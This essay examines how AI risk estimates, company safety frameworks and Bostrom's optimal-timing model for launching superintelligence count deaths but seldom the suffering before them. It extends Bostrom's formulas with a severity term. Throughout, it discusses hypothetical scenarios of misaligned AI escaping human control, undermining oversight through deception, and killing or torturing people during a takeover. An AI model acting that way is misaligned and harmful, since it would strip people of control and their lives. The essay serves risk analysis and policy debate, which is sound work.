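Most published assessments of AI risk count deaths, extinction or a permanent loss of control. Very few try to measure how much people would suffer first, so a takeover that killed everyone in three seconds could get the same score as one that took ten years.

The figure people quote most often is *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. It has no agreed definition. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20 percent, but only 11 points of that came from takeovers. The other 9 came from causes such as more destructive wars. He also gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that period:

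*22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die for other reasons) + 15% (other failures, such as a permanent dystopia) = 46%.*

Christiano could therefore have given his p(doom) as 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent without changing any of his views. The dystopias could involve suffering, but he didn't estimate how many of them would be miserable or for how long.

### What forecasters estimate

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a survey for AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Only one version had a deadline, which was 100 years.

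The phrase combines outcomes that would feel very different. One researcher might be thinking of a painless extinction, another of centuries of servitude, and a third of comfortable people who no longer control anything. The survey also asked researchers to divide their probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. Someone who expected long-lasting misery could have assigned probability to that worst category, but so could someone who expected instant death, and their answers would have looked the same.

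The wording of such questions can greatly affect the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that the same survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Asking about the same milestone in different ways moved the dates by 10 to 15 years. You can learn even less about how people would die from a single percentage for "extinction or disempowerment".

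The Forecasting Research Institute used more precise definitions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave about 2 percent and 0.4 percent.

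These definitions let people check a forecast, but they can miss a slow disaster. Suppose AI killed 2 percent of the remaining population every year. If we ignore births and ordinary deaths, about 9.6 percent of people would die in any five-year period, so the disaster would never count as a catastrophe, even though more than half of humanity would be dead after 40 years. And if an AI kept 10,000 people in captivity, humanity wouldn't be extinct, however badly the AI treated them.

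A later Forecasting Research Institute project, published in 2024, came closer to counting suffering. The institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to consider a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low self-reported well-being. That measure could capture a miserable life under AI rule, but it wouldn't distinguish a quick extinction from a painful one.

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is unusual in estimating how many people would die if a takeover happened. He acknowledges in a footnote that people could face outcomes as bad as death or worse, but he doesn't estimate their probability. His total counts someone who suffered for years before an AI killed them the same as someone killed in their sleep.

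### What governments and companies look for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote to inform governments, describes loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with control very hard or impossible to regain. This description leaves open whether people survive. The report discusses harms that people live through, such as sexual images made without their consent, but it has no comparable measure of what people would experience after losing control.

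AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level in a category if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Grave injuries usually involve suffering, but OpenAI doesn't consider how bad the suffering is or how long it lasts.

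Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for models that could substantially help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. Its thresholds for deceptive AI concern whether a model could undermine human control. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

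| Assessment | Outcome | Time window | Does suffering appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | Not separately |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | More than 10% of people die, or fewer than 5,000 remain | Five years for the 10%; forecasts run to 2100 | No |
| Christiano's *My views on "doom"* | Takeover, most people dying, or an irreversibly worse future | Ten years after powerful AI | Only as part of "dystopia" |
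| *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* | Share of people who die, and extinction | 300 years for extinction | Mentioned, but not estimated |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Loss of control | None | Not in the definition |
| OpenAI framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or huge economic damage | None | Through grave injury |
| Anthropic policy (2023) | Thousands dead or huge economic damage, as examples | None | No |
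| Google DeepMind framework (2025) | Mass casualties, or loss of human control | None | Not separately |

Counting deaths is practical because a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release can estimate the deaths from a pandemic more easily than the pain. A threshold of thousands of deaths would also cover most attacks that cause large-scale suffering. Such thresholds are therefore reasonable for identifying dangerous models, but they are much less useful for comparing catastrophes that are all far above the threshold.

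### A model that counts years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if you care only about people alive now. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill you. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure disease and ageing.

In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. A failed launch causes "immediate universal death". If *x* is the chance of failure, launching now gives people more years on average than never launching if

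*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.*

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

These limits are not a recommendation to accept a 97 percent risk. The choice is between launching now and never launching, but people might be able to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom therefore calculates the best delay. If the risk starts at *p* and safety research keeps reducing it, the best time to launch is

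*t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].*

Here *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, *m₀* is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1 in 40), and *m₁* is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the result is zero or less, people should launch at once. The formula compares the lives that better safety would save with the lives that would be lost during the wait.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about eight months. Bostrom shows how other assumptions change this:

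- If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the delay grows to 2.6 years.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good, people should launch immediately.
- If people are also fairly cautious about gambling with their lives, they should wait 1.1 years.

The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Faster research can shorten the wait because the risk soon becomes low enough to accept. When research is very slow, people gain too little by waiting to justify a long delay, unless the risk starts very high.

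In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers can study the real system. Bostrom advises developing it quickly and then being ready to pause, often for a few months or years, before releasing it widely. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, developers should wait longer when it fails them. He adds that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or causing a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

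### Adding suffering to the model

In Bostrom's model, a failed launch causes no suffering because everyone dies immediately. The model includes quality of life, but he assumes it is always positive, so no year of life can be worse than being dead.

We can add suffering with the severity scale from the previous section, on which *D* years at severity *w* before death are worse than dying at once by *(w − 1) × D* healthy years. The highest acceptable risk becomes

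*1,360 ÷ [1,400 + (w − 1) × D].*

The best delay also gets longer, by

*(1 ÷ r) × ln[1 + (w − 1) × D ÷ L],*

where *L* is what a successful launch is worth in healthy years. The table applies this to the example in which the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The last column also discounts the suffering.

| What a failed launch does | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay | Best delay if future years count 3% less each year |
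|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone at once | 97% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| A week at severity 10, then death | 97% | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| A week at severity 100, then death | 97% | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| Ten years at severity 10, then death | 91% | 15 months | 14 years |
| Ten years at severity 100, then death | 57% | 5.7 years | 34 years |

A decade of severe suffering before death can change Bostrom's result, though a week of it hardly does. Discounting makes the suffering count for much more relative to the 1,400 years, because the suffering would start soon after a failed launch and most of those years are far in the future. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, so a decade of severe suffering is large by comparison.

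These delays assume that every failed launch would cause the same suffering. If only some did, you would use the average suffering across all failed launches. Ten years at a severity of 0.5 would be better than dying at once, so a slow death of that kind would slightly raise the acceptable risk rather than lower it.

### Outcomes worse than death

One critic objected that Bostrom's paper compares an ordinary life, a very long life and death, but leaves out futures worse than death. This critic worried most about AI that obeyed a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in servitude forever.

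Even a small chance of such a future could matter. If one failed launch in a hundred left people alive for 1,400 years at severity 10, and the other 99 killed everyone at once, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 89 percent. At one in ten, it would fall to 51 percent. As with the s-risks discussed earlier, nobody has a good estimate of this chance.

Another reader replied that Bostrom had deliberately left these futures out. Bostrom limits the paper to "mundane" considerations and sets aside "arcane" ones, such as conscious digital minds and trade between superintelligences. That is a fair way to divide up a difficult problem, but lasting oppression is hardly arcane, since people have lived under tyrants for thousands of years and the debate about AI already includes the fear that an enemy will win permanently.

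The omission also affects what Bostrom says about survivors. His main calculation assumes that failure means extinction. He notes that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100 percent, because it is far from certain that such an AI would kill everyone. If half of humanity survived and lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 700 years per person, much more than 40. But those extra years help only if the survivors' lives are worth living, and at severity 1 they would be worth nothing.

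He also suggests that the risk in the model could stand for the share of people who die. If we take that literally, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would pass the simplest test, because the surviving 4 percent would gain enough years to raise the average. Few people would accept that result. The problem comes from adding up life-years, and counting suffering would not fix it.

Other critics reject the focus on people alive now. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader compared the paper to advice for someone who didn't mind killing others to avoid dying. The reader added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's whole future on tiny chances of immortality. Another pointed out that people want things life-years don't measure, such as happy children or a world that doesn't end.

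Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole and only wanted to work out what it implies. He argued that governments already spend much more on their current citizens than on distant generations. The first reader accepted that governments care less about future people, but said this was very different from not minding if humanity went extinct.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, but his advice to move quickly towards artificial general intelligence is easy to quote without that warning. The advice also depends on the assumption that failure would be painless.

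### Has AI governance overlooked suffering?

In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue that policymakers have largely ignored the risk of intense, large-scale suffering. They blame society's values more than any technical problem. For example, an AI that faithfully learned those values might preserve and greatly expand factory farming.

Leighton and Veldran divide the risks into three groups. First, people could misuse AI, for instance to monitor and punish a population. Second, a misaligned AI could escape control and exploit people, hurt them as a side effect of its goals, or use pain to make them obey. Finally, an AI could escape control while following flawed human values. They want developers to assess how their systems affect suffering and to keep responsible humans in charge. They also call for international cooperation based on compassion.

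The comparison of assessments supports part of their complaint, because forecasters and companies define extinction and mass casualties in detail but have no similar definition of suffering. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* also argues that suffering has received comparatively little attention, although AI governance already covers safety, security, fairness and existential risk.

But most of the scenarios on Leighton and Veldran's list are not about suffering before death. Unemployment, addictive products and the suffering of digital minds would each need different policies. The list also includes an AI that kills people because they are in its way, whether or not they suffer, and one that ends all life out of misplaced kindness. Counting these harms together would make it hard to see which of them a policy reduced.

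Yudkowsky argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people rather than torture them. This is a reason to give long-lasting suffering less weight than extinction, but it doesn't show that the deaths would be quick. The argument also doesn't apply to cruel people who control an obedient AI.

Following the paper's advice too directly is also risky, because an AI designed to prevent suffering would be vulnerable to the reversed-goal error described earlier. A government could avoid this by measuring suffering itself without making its prevention an AI's main goal.

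Leighton directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and his concern extends beyond AI. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, he gives the example of dying patients who can't get morphine. Better access to painkillers would help people whether or not AI ever harms them, so this is one of the easiest parts of his programme to support.

### Does the death toll change what to do?

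People who disagree about how many would die after a takeover often agree that the answer matters little in practice. Greenblatt writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that raising your estimate of the average death toll from 25 to 90 percent of people probably shouldn't change your actions much. Humans would lose control of the future either way, and he expects that future to be much less good.

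In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says the probability of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. He also cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not only whether people survive. Soares, who is much more confident that everyone would die, agrees that the exact fate of any survivors matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

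This argument is strong if you share their concern for the long-term future, but weaker if you mainly care about people alive today. In that case, a takeover that killed 90 percent of people would be 3.6 times as bad as one that killed 25 percent, and years of suffering could make it even worse.

Counting suffering before death makes the estimated harm of a takeover larger, but it doesn't necessarily change which policy is best. Suppose one safety measure cuts the chance of takeover from 20 to 10 percent, and another cuts it to 15 percent for the same price. The first is better whether a takeover would be painless or agonising. Counting suffering changes the choice only if the measures also differ in how they affect the suffering a takeover would cause, or if the extra harm justifies paying for a measure that would otherwise cost too much.

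### When could the interval matter?

The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict or near misses. Such research might prevent a great deal of suffering without making a takeover much less likely, so someone who counted only takeovers or extinctions would have little reason to fund it.

The length of the interval could also affect when to launch a powerful AI. If failure would mean a terrible decade, the extended version of Bostrom's model favours waiting longer, as long as waiting makes failure less likely. The earlier argument about weak AIs also favours delay, but only if humanity is going to lose anyway. If delay made a takeover more likely, the two arguments could conflict.

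A third decision is how much to prepare for attacks that many people would survive. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run. Stores of food and medicine could save lives in a pandemic or a long blackout, though they would do nothing against Yudkowsky's three-second attack.

In the earlier invented example, preparations that cut the suffering from the middling AI's failed attempt by a tenth would prevent 200 million person-years of suffering, more than sparing all of humanity a week of suffering before extinction. If Levin is right that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, such preparations would help less against the final takeover, but they would still help against weaker AIs and human attackers.

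In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter argued that telling the public they will almost certainly die is misleading if the real danger is that humanity loses most of the universe. Most people, the commenter said, care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter compared such a warning to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

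Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He thought every plausible future after such a takeover involved something he would call death. He thought remote possibilities, such as aliens bringing people back, shouldn't stop him from warning about a lethal danger. He also suspected people would care about more than their own families if they thought about it carefully.

The commenter's standard should also apply to claims about how quickly an AI would kill people. Someone who tells the public that everyone will die in the same second, or that they will suffer for years, is describing one scenario among many. The surveys by Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, so these details could strongly affect how they react.

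The interval before death may matter most to individuals. Bostrom points out that people who are old or seriously ill have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain from a cure, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. But an old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. If a failed launch meant years of suffering, more people would have a reason to wait, including some who would accept a risk of sudden death.

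Someone deciding whether to have a child faces a similar choice. Beckstead and colleagues give the example, unrelated to AI, of a child who would suffer constantly and die young. A child who lived happily for ten years before a sudden attack wouldn't fit that example. The case is harder if the takeover is slow. On the severity scale, ten good years followed by ten years at severity 2 add up to zero. A parent would also have to consider the chance that no takeover happens and the child has a long life.
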